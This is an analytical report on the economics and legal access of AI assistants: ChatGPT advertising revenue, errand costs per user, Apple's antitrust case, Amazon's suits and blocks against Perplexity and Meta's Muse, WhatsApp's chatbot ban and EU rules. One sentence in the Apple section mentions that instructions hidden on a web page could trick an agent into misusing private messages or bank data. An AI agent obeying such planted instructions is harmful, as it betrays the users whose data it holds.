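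By the end of August, the service had tens of thousands of advertisers and annualized revenue of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the annualized rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) points out that the $3 billion rate may be a seasonal peak. Meta takes in $3 billion from advertising in less than five days.

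OpenAI earns about a tenth of a cent in ad revenue per ChatGPT message. This estimate uses the $2 billion rate for ads and about 2 trillion messages a year, which is the total if the average user sends four to five a day. Google earns about 5 cents per search, or 50 times as much, based on its search revenue and Alphabet's figure of roughly 5 trillion searches a year. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because many ChatGPT messages come from subscribers who don't see ads or from countries where OpenAI has only just begun to sell them, and because Google's figure includes some revenue from outside search.

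OpenAI can probably narrow the gap by showing more ads and selling them in more countries, but it also has to persuade advertisers that the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several advertising agencies wrote on LinkedIn in August that they were not seeing results. These are anecdotes from the service's first months, and revenue has tripled since then.

Landymore writes that the ads angered many users. ChatGPT still grew from 900 million weekly users in February to 1.2 billion in September, so any harm to its worldwide growth was probably small. But growth elsewhere could hide losses in the United States, where the ads have run longest. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding ads from a random group of free users and comparing how often they and other free users return.

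### What Meta gets from Muse

Meta can benefit from Muse without showing ads in it. In September, Meta introduced a version for small businesses that connects to their Instagram and Meta advertising accounts, and to outside services such as Shopify and Stripe. It can analyze sales and improve a business's ads, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI现场翻车，发布个人AI助手Dots迎战Meta Muse，但是*. A business that finds advertising easier may buy more of it. If Muse raised Meta's advertising revenue by 1%, Meta would gain $630 million a quarter, almost as much as ChatGPT's ads would bring in at their Cyber Monday rate.

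Meta also charges for a higher tier of Muse. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's $500 plan is five times the price, which implies that Meta charges about $100 a month. Meta has not shown that Muse increases advertising, and it doesn't report Muse's costs or revenue separately in its results.

### How many errands each user could pay for

OpenAI's $10 billion in quarterly revenue comes to $8.33 per weekly user, or $2.78 a month. Consumers account for half of that, or $1.39 a month. Meta's $64.6 billion comes to $17.75 per daily user, or $5.92 a month. Meta's figure would be somewhat lower per weekly user, because some people don't open its apps every day.

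The first two costs in the table are the LifeVal estimates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 at the highest setting, from *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*. The GPT-6.2 Sol cost of $2.86 is a rough estimate, calculated as a seventh of GPT-6 Astra's cost. The last row assumes a further tenfold fall in cost. The other columns show how many errands a month each amount would cover.

| Cost per errand | OpenAI, all revenue | OpenAI, consumer revenue | Meta | A $20 subscriber |
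|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| $9.65 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| $2.86 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| $0.29 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 69 |

These numbers are too high in one respect, because they assume the company spends all its revenue on errands and nothing on training models, paying staff or answering ordinary questions. Failed attempts also cost money. But LifeVal's errands are fairly hard, and many everyday ones would need only a cheaper model or less reasoning. The costs used here are the prices OpenAI charges developers, which may be well above its own costs.

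Advertising at the Cyber Monday rate brings in about $2.70 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying. That would pay for about one errand, which costs $2.86. OpenAI can't offer everyone a capable agent at today's prices unless business customers or investors cover most of the cost. Small fees on purchases would help only with errands that end in a sale.

Meta couldn't afford to give all its users an agent either, though it can subsidize more people for longer. If each of Muse's 10 million users ran ten errands a month at $2.86 each, Meta would pay about $860 million a quarter, less than 4% of its operating profit before the legal charge. Doing the same for all 3.64 billion users of its apps would cost more than $300 billion a quarter, nearly five times its revenue. For now, an incumbent's advantage is that it can give an agent to tens of millions of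 people while it waits for costs to fall. Tencent plans to reach all of WeChat's users more cheaply by giving them a weaker assistant.

### Investment or weakness

OpenAI's losses could be an investment in future profits or a sign that its business doesn't work. The reported totals fit both explanations because they don't separate the cost of training new models from the cost of serving customers. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 of extra costs for each extra dollar of revenue. If most of those extra costs went into training, OpenAI could eventually spend less on training and keep the revenue. If they went into serving the new customers, growth would make the losses larger.

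Even that separation might not settle the matter, because OpenAI may have to keep training new models to stop its users from leaving for Gemini or Claude, which would make training a regular cost of staying in business. This is more likely if Evans is right that the leading models are hard to tell apart. The revenue is also hard to interpret because OpenAI cut its prices sharply in 2026, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports. Customers won by price cuts may stay for years or leave when a competitor is cheaper.

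Investors have funded the losses so far, but they have recently become less willing to do so. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had completed an initial $11 billion. By December it was struggling to reach a target of $20 billion, even after lowering both the valuation and the amount it wanted, according to the Financial Times report that Forlini cites. At the rate OpenAI expects to use cash this year, $20 billion would last a little over five months.

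Better evidence would come from tracking the people who joined ChatGPT in a given month and comparing the revenue from them, including advertising, with the cost of serving them. If the balance improves the longer they stay, OpenAI has a reason to keep spending on new users. It would also need to report separately on people who use agents, since a profitable chat user could become unprofitable by giving an agent a few errands a week. OpenAI has delayed its share listing until 2027, and the filing for it should at least include audited accounts.

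## Contracts, court cases and rules on who may shut an assistant out

Even if OpenAI could afford to run errands for everyone, it would still need access to other companies' phones, shops and messaging apps. American companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with, so an incumbent can block an assistant unless a specific law or court order prevents it.

### Apple and the super apps it feared

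The US government sued Apple in March 2024, and by June of that year, nineteen states and the District of Columbia were part of the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) accuses Apple of protecting a smartphone monopoly by hindering products, including super apps, that would make it easier to leave the iPhone.

The government argues, as xAI did later, that someone who plays games, orders taxis and pays in a super app could switch to an Android phone and lose little. Developers could also write one mini program instead of separate apps for iPhones and Android.

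The complaint quotes Apple staff making this argument. One manager said that letting super apps become the main gateway for such activities would "let the barbarians in at the gate". A presentation to Apple's board called super apps a "major headwind" to iPhone sales in countries where they were popular. In 2017 Apple worried that a particular American company might build one and turn phones into interchangeable hardware. Another executive saw the appeal of mini programs to users, asking who wouldn't want apps that were faster and easier to find.

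According to the complaint, Apple then made mini programs hard to find and earn money from. From at least 2017, an American app could show them only as a plain text list, without icons or categories such as "recently played". Apple also kept mini programs from using its payment system, even if their developers were willing to pay its commission, and stopped super apps from creating a virtual currency instead.

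The government's lawyers chose these quotations to support their case, but they are still good evidence that Apple saw super apps as a threat. They are weaker evidence that Apple's rules are the reason America has none. According to the complaint, Apple has a little over 65% of the American smartphone market. No super app took hold on the other phones either, although Apple's rules did not apply to them. The government can reply that few companies will invest in a product that most American phone owners can't use properly. But Messenger's bots also failed because they understood little and offered few things people couldn't already do.

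Apple says its restrictions protect privacy and security. The Justice Department calls this an "elastic shield" that Apple stretches to suit its finances, and notes that Apple accepts billions of dollars a year to make Google the default search engine when more private ones exist. Apple's other rules may still be necessary, since a mini program could mislead users or collect their data. But it is hard to see how replacing icons with a text list would make a mini program safer.

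In June 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the Justice Department's lawsuit against Apple. He had to assume at that stage that the government's factual claims were true, so his decision doesn't show that they are. Apple filed its formal answer the next month, saying that the lawsuit threatened the principles that set the iPhone apart and that its store already offered many super apps (Miller, 2025, *Apple slams DOJ lawsuit*).

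Apple made several offers to settle the case in 2026, The Irish Times reported that July in *Apple in early settlement talks with US justice department over antitrust case* (2026). The government's antitrust chief wanted to quickly resolve cases inherited from the previous administration, according to *Apple is in early settlement talks with the DOJ* (Constantin, 2026). But the case was still going in October, when the two sides told the court they could not agree on a cutoff date for the documents Apple must hand over, according to *Apple and DOJ at impasse over document cutoff in antitrust lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026).

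That disagreement could matter for assistants because OpenAI introduced apps in ChatGPT in October 2025 and Apple presented Siri AI in June 2026. If the court sets an earlier cutoff, the evidence will cover how Apple treated apps like WeChat but not how it treats ChatGPT. A settlement could also loosen the rules on mini programs without giving other assistants any of Siri's privileges.

The government won a similar case against Microsoft in 2001. An appeals court found that Microsoft had illegally protected Windows by obstructing Netscape's browser, which might have let people run the same programs on any computer. But by then Netscape had lost most of its users. A ruling against Apple could likewise come too late to help OpenAI.

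### What a rival assistant may do on an iPhone

Apple began relaxing its rules before the government sued. In January 2024 it let mini programs and chatbots inside other apps use its payment system, and in late 2025 it introduced the 15% commission for mini programs. The company that runs the main app must still give Apple an index of its mini programs and can't let them use the iPhone's own functions without Apple's permission.

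Apple takes a commission on digital purchases, such as game credits, but not on groceries or hotel rooms. OpenAI can therefore offer Zillow's map or a hotel booking inside ChatGPT without giving Apple a share of the sale.

Siri's privileges are a bigger obstacle. Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its models on Google's Gemini under a multi-year agreement. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. Google supplies the technology, but Apple still controls what users see and which apps Siri can operate. Siri has also been able to pass questions to ChatGPT since December 2024. This brings OpenAI some requests, but only after the user starts with Siri.

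After a new competition law took full effect in Japan in December 2025, Apple let iPhone users there open another company's voice assistant with the side button, which normally opens Siri. Americans with recent iPhones can assign ChatGPT to a different button, but they cannot replace Siri on the side button. Because Apple made the change only in Japan, researchers could directly test how much the button affects ChatGPT use by comparing iPhones in Japan and elsewhere before and after the change, as Akesson and colleagues did for Firefox in Europe.

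Apple has a serious security argument against letting outside agents operate other apps. Such an agent could read private messages and bank balances, and instructions hidden on a web page might trick it into misusing that information. Siri faces some of the same risks, but Apple can reply that it controls where Siri's data goes and can fix Siri itself. A less restrictive rule would let users give an outside assistant access to one app at a time, with the same confirmation steps that Apple requires of Siri.

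A company can also avoid some of Apple's restrictions by running its agent elsewhere. Muse works on a computer in Meta's cloud, so the iPhone app mainly has to send it instructions and show the results. Apple doesn't let Muse tap buttons in the Amazon app, but Muse can still open Amazon's website on Meta's computer, and Amazon then has to decide whether to allow it.

### OpenAI's own device

OpenAI is also developing hardware, which would give it a device on which Apple doesn't control the default assistant. In 2025 it agreed to buy io, a company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. OpenAI told a court in February 2026 that it would not ship its first device before the end of February 2027.

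Every request to this device could go to ChatGPT first. But most buyers would presumably keep their phones, and a device used alongside an iPhone would still depend on Apple for access to much of what is on the phone. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Apple prevents other companies' smartwatches from replying to messages or keeping a steady connection to an iPhone. An OpenAI device could face similar limits when announcing a text message or telling the user that a taxi has arrived.

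A device that worked without a phone would avoid this problem but would need its own way to reach people. It couldn't send a WhatsApp message without Meta's cooperation, and without a screen, comparing hotel rooms on it would be hard. The device would therefore help OpenAI most with requests that start and end in conversation, which ChatGPT already handles well.

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of taking trade secrets. The trial will not begin before July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). OpenAI could therefore start selling its device several months before the trial, unless Apple persuades the court to intervene first.

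Trade-secret law does not forbid hiring a competitor's engineers or using their general skills. Apple has to show that OpenAI wrongfully obtained or used specific information Apple had kept secret. If any of that information is in the device's design, OpenAI might have to change the product or pay damages. The suit could also make some suppliers more cautious about working with OpenAI. The suit does not affect ChatGPT's existing app.

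### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most important American ruling on shopping agents so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. When a user asks Comet's assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click, and the assistant carries it out in the user's browser.

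Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's agents could not use its store. Amazon objected that the assistant did not identify itself. If it had, Amazon could have blocked it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of losses in a year.

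The customer had agreed to let the assistant in, but Amazon had not. In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon would probably win and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out and destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on an earlier case, in which a company called Power Ventures kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court suspended the judge's order while it considered the appeal.

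On August 4 the appeals court threw out the order. The court reasoned in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026) that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant is a tool. The shopper's browser requested the pages from Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and returned instructions, so the court concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court was also reluctant to interpret a criminal law in a way that might make ordinary shoppers accomplices to hacking.

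Amazon had argued that the assistant might choose worse prices or delivery options and so damage customers' trust in the store. The court considered this evidence weak, partly because customers had chosen to use the assistant and might not blame Amazon for its mistakes. It was also unconvinced by Amazon's security evidence. Perplexity said Amazon's expert had been unable to reproduce the risks fully, and only one of his examples involved a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon.

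The ruling helps independent assistants, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that it covers agents running on a shopper's own machine. Muse and OpenAI's Dots run on cloud computers, which contact Amazon's servers directly. The court did not decide how the law applies to them, and Amazon would have a stronger argument that Meta or OpenAI, rather than the shopper, is gaining access. So an agent that runs in the cloud to get around Apple's restrictions may lose some of its legal protection against Amazon.

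The court also left Amazon free to set rules for its customers in its terms of service. It did not order Amazon to admit any agent, so Amazon can still try to detect and block agents.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

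Contract law gives Amazon a simpler argument, because its customers have agreed to its conditions of use. If those conditions forbid unauthorized agents, a customer who uses one is breaking the agreement, and Amazon could close the account. Suing Perplexity for inducing customers to break their agreements would be harder, because Amazon would normally have to prove that Perplexity knew about the agreements, meant to disrupt them and caused real harm. Amazon's warnings help show that Perplexity knew, but its evidence of harm has already failed to persuade one court. The accusation about Perplexity's servers could matter more, because if they contacted Amazon's servers directly, the facts behind the August ruling would no longer hold.

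### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20, less than two weeks after its release. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's conditions. Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse, Constantin reports.

Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, collects account data, stores customers' login details and bypasses Amazon's personalized recommendations. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use a password without seeing it, because the password stays in secure storage. The two companies' claims about passwords could both be true, because the AI model may never see the password even though Meta's systems store it. A security failure in those systems could still expose Amazon accounts.

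A connector would largely solve that problem, but Meta can't set one up alone. Muse needs the customer's login partly because Amazon won't offer an alternative.

Identification has a similar difficulty. A shop has good reasons to want to know whether a visitor is software, especially to detect fraud. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Companies would have more reason to be open about their agents if the law both required agents to identify themselves and limited the grounds on which a very large shop could refuse them.

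Amazon says that apps that buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. But CNBC reported in January 2026 that some small retailers had found their products in Amazon's own program for buying from other shops without having agreed to join. Amazon said they could opt out. Its complaint about Muse would be more convincing if it asked shops for permission first.

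Advertising is another possible motive. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) notes that Amazon's advertising brought in $68 billion in 2025, and Perplexity has accused Amazon of suing to protect that income. Suppose Amazon makes $3 on the goods in an average order and another $3 from ads the shopper sees along the way. If it admits an agent that ignores ads, it makes $3. If it blocks the agent and a share s of the customers buy elsewhere, while the others come to Amazon themselves, it makes an average of

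6(1 − s)

dollars. Blocking is then more profitable as long as fewer than half of the customers buy elsewhere. That is probably true today, because many Muse users have Amazon accounts and can simply open the app. If people came to rely on agents for most of their shopping, more of them would let the agent choose another shop, and Amazon would have a stronger reason to let it in.

Muse can do without Amazon for now. Two months after the block, it was placing more orders than any other agent at the merchants Forter tracks. But being unable to shop at America's largest online store makes it a less convincing super app.

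Amazon has restricted OpenAI too. In November 2025 it told two more OpenAI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to access its site. One fetches live pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). TechSpot reported in September that Amazon was also working to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents.

Amazon's position may still change. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that he expected the company to work with outside agents over time. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which will also develop models for Amazon's own consumer products. That makes a deal over shopping in ChatGPT more plausible, but the terms would probably protect Amazon's advertising or pay Amazon in return. A smaller assistant such as Perplexity's could not count on the same deal.

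### Chatbots on WhatsApp

OpenAI and others used to offer their assistants inside WhatsApp through Meta's system for businesses. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots starting January 15, 2026, though its own assistant remained in the app. An airline can still use AI to answer its passengers' questions there, but OpenAI can't offer ChatGPT as a standalone service.

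Meta said it had designed the system for businesses to talk to their customers and that chatbots strained it by sending so many messages. That could justify a fee or a limit on messages, but it is a weaker reason to ban one kind of service completely, particularly one that competes with Meta's own.

In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival chatbots on WhatsApp in Italy while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month, and in February 2026 it said it intended to order a similar suspension across most of Europe. Meta responded in March by offering to let the chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year if they paid about 5 to 13 euro cents per message, depending on the country.

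That fee is too high for a free assistant. If a typical user received four to five answers a day, as ChatGPT's average user seems to, OpenAI would owe Meta roughly €7 to €18 a month per user. OpenAI earns about $1.39 a month from consumers per weekly user. Meta's offer therefore helps companies that charge for a specialized service much more than it helps ChatGPT.

Losing WhatsApp hasn't hurt ChatGPT much so far. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there, compared with the 1.2 billion who now use it every week. The ban would hurt new companies more, because WhatsApp offered them a way to reach people who had never heard of their app. Even a complete victory in Europe would only let people talk to ChatGPT in WhatsApp. ChatGPT still couldn't read their chats or message their friends for them, which would be useful in a super app.

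### What Google may pay for

Google lost the US government's case over its search monopoly in 2024, and in September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta decided what it had to change. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because AI assistants had begun to compete with search engines. But he extended his restrictions to Gemini so that Google could not repeat its search tactics with its AI assistant.

Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome or the Gemini app. It can't withhold its app store from phone makers that decline to install Gemini, or stop phone makers from installing ChatGPT. In December the judge also limited contracts that make a Google product the default to one year.

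But Google can still pay to be the default. Mehta was concerned that a ban on payments would hurt the companies that receive them, such as Apple and Mozilla. The ban on exclusive contracts helps OpenAI get its app onto a phone, since a phone can hold several assistant apps. It helps less with the button that opens the assistant, because only one assistant can be the default. OpenAI could bid for the default each year, but it would have to outbid Google, which has more than six times OpenAI's revenue.

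The ruling may not settle whether its restrictions apply to Google's agreement to supply models to Apple. The restrictions concern the distribution of Google's products, and Siri is Apple's product, even if it uses Google's technology. Google can therefore profit from the iPhone's default assistant without making the Gemini app the default.

Another part of the judgment could be more useful to OpenAI. Google has to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data about what users click, and offer them search results for a limited time. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results in 2024, and Google refused. OpenAI executive Nick Turley told the court that such access would help the company build a better product.

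Google argues that sharing this data endangers its users' privacy and hands its work to competitors. The judge limited what Google must share and required safeguards for people's identities. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data-sharing rules in the meantime. The government then also appealed.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further than any of these American cases because it gives other companies a right to some of the access they want. If Apple lets its own services use an iPhone function, it must generally offer other companies equally effective access for free, and the same applies to Google and Android. Both companies may take steps to protect the device's security, but only if they are necessary and proportionate.

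In March 2025 the European Commission told Apple how to comply with the Digital Markets Act for nine features, mostly ones that headphones and watches use. For example, Apple must let other companies' devices show and respond to iPhone notifications. Apple challenged the decision in court. If the decision stands, an OpenAI device could work better with an iPhone in the EU than in the US.

The European Commission then turned to assistants. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other AI services access to the Android functions that Gemini uses. It is also considering which search data Google must share with chatbot makers. Access to Android functions could help ChatGPT more than a choice screen would, because being the default assistant is of limited use if ChatGPT can't do what Gemini can.

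The equal-access rule requires Apple to share what it offers its own services, so Apple can avoid sharing a feature by not offering it in Europe. Apple has already delayed several features there, including one that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, and blamed the law. If Apple withheld Siri's ability to operate apps there, the rule would not give OpenAI that access, although OpenAI would compete with a weaker Siri.

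Apple argues that the law forces it to expose private information. In December 2024 it said Meta had made 15 requests for access to iPhone functions, and that granting them could let Meta read a user's messages and emails and see which apps they use. Meta replied that Apple uses privacy as an excuse whenever someone accuses it of harming competition. Meta's reply would be more convincing if the company had not kept other assistants out of WhatsApp. Apple is probably right that some users would approve a request without understanding how much they were sharing. Narrower permissions would deal with that risk better than either company's preferred rule.

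The law could eventually restrict ChatGPT as well, because virtual assistants are among the services that the Commission can regulate once they become an important way for businesses to reach customers. If ChatGPT became a super app in Europe, OpenAI might have to treat the companies inside it fairly. For example, it could not rank its own travel service above Booking.com's without good reason.

### Rules for an agent that buys

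Even an agent that every shop accepted would have to comply with payment rules. In Europe, a customer paying online usually has to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. Their approval must be for a specific amount and shop. An agent can fill the basket on its own, but it will often have to wait for the customer to approve the payment.

If a grocer weighs the potatoes and the total rises above the amount the customer approved, the customer may have to approve the payment again. Exceptions include some payments under €30 and payments to shops the customer has told their bank to trust. These make routine orders easier, but they don't let an agent spend freely at a shop it has just discovered.

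The requirement applies to Gemini and Siri as much as to ChatGPT, but it favors companies whose payment systems people already use. An iPhone owner can approve an Apple Pay purchase by looking at the phone. OpenAI can accept Apple Pay in ChatGPT, which saves it from building a wallet but leaves Apple involved in the purchase.

American law requires less at the time of payment, so disputes tend to arise afterward. A contract made by software can be valid if the software's actions are legally attributable to the customer. If a thief steals a credit card number from an agent's storage, federal law limits the customer's loss to $50. But if the agent orders the wrong shoes, the bank may say that the customer authorized the purchase by giving the agent the card.

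Debit cards may be riskier. If a customer gives their card to someone who then spends more than they should, the law generally doesn't protect the customer until they tell the bank to stop the payments. Congress wrote that rule with people in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to software. An assistant's maker could remove much of the uncertainty by promising to cover purchases its agent makes without permission. A large company like Google could afford this more easily than a startup.

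The agent also collects sensitive information. Under European data-protection law, its maker must have a legal reason to use personal data and should not collect more than the task requires. Using health data usually requires the user's explicit consent, so ordering from a pharmacy calls for more care than ordering shoes. An agent that reads email also handles information about people who never agreed to use the agent.

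These duties add to the cost of running an agent, but the law also gives users rights that could help an independent assistant. Europeans can ask a company for the personal data they have given it and, where technically possible, have that data sent to another company. The Digital Markets Act gives them stronger rights over data held by the largest platforms, including the right to give a service they choose continuous access to it. Someone could therefore ask Amazon to share their purchase history with ChatGPT, which would help ChatGPT find their usual coffee even if it couldn't place the order on Amazon.

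The general right to move data also applies to OpenAI. A user could take their past conversations to Gemini, although the law probably doesn't cover everything ChatGPT has inferred from them.
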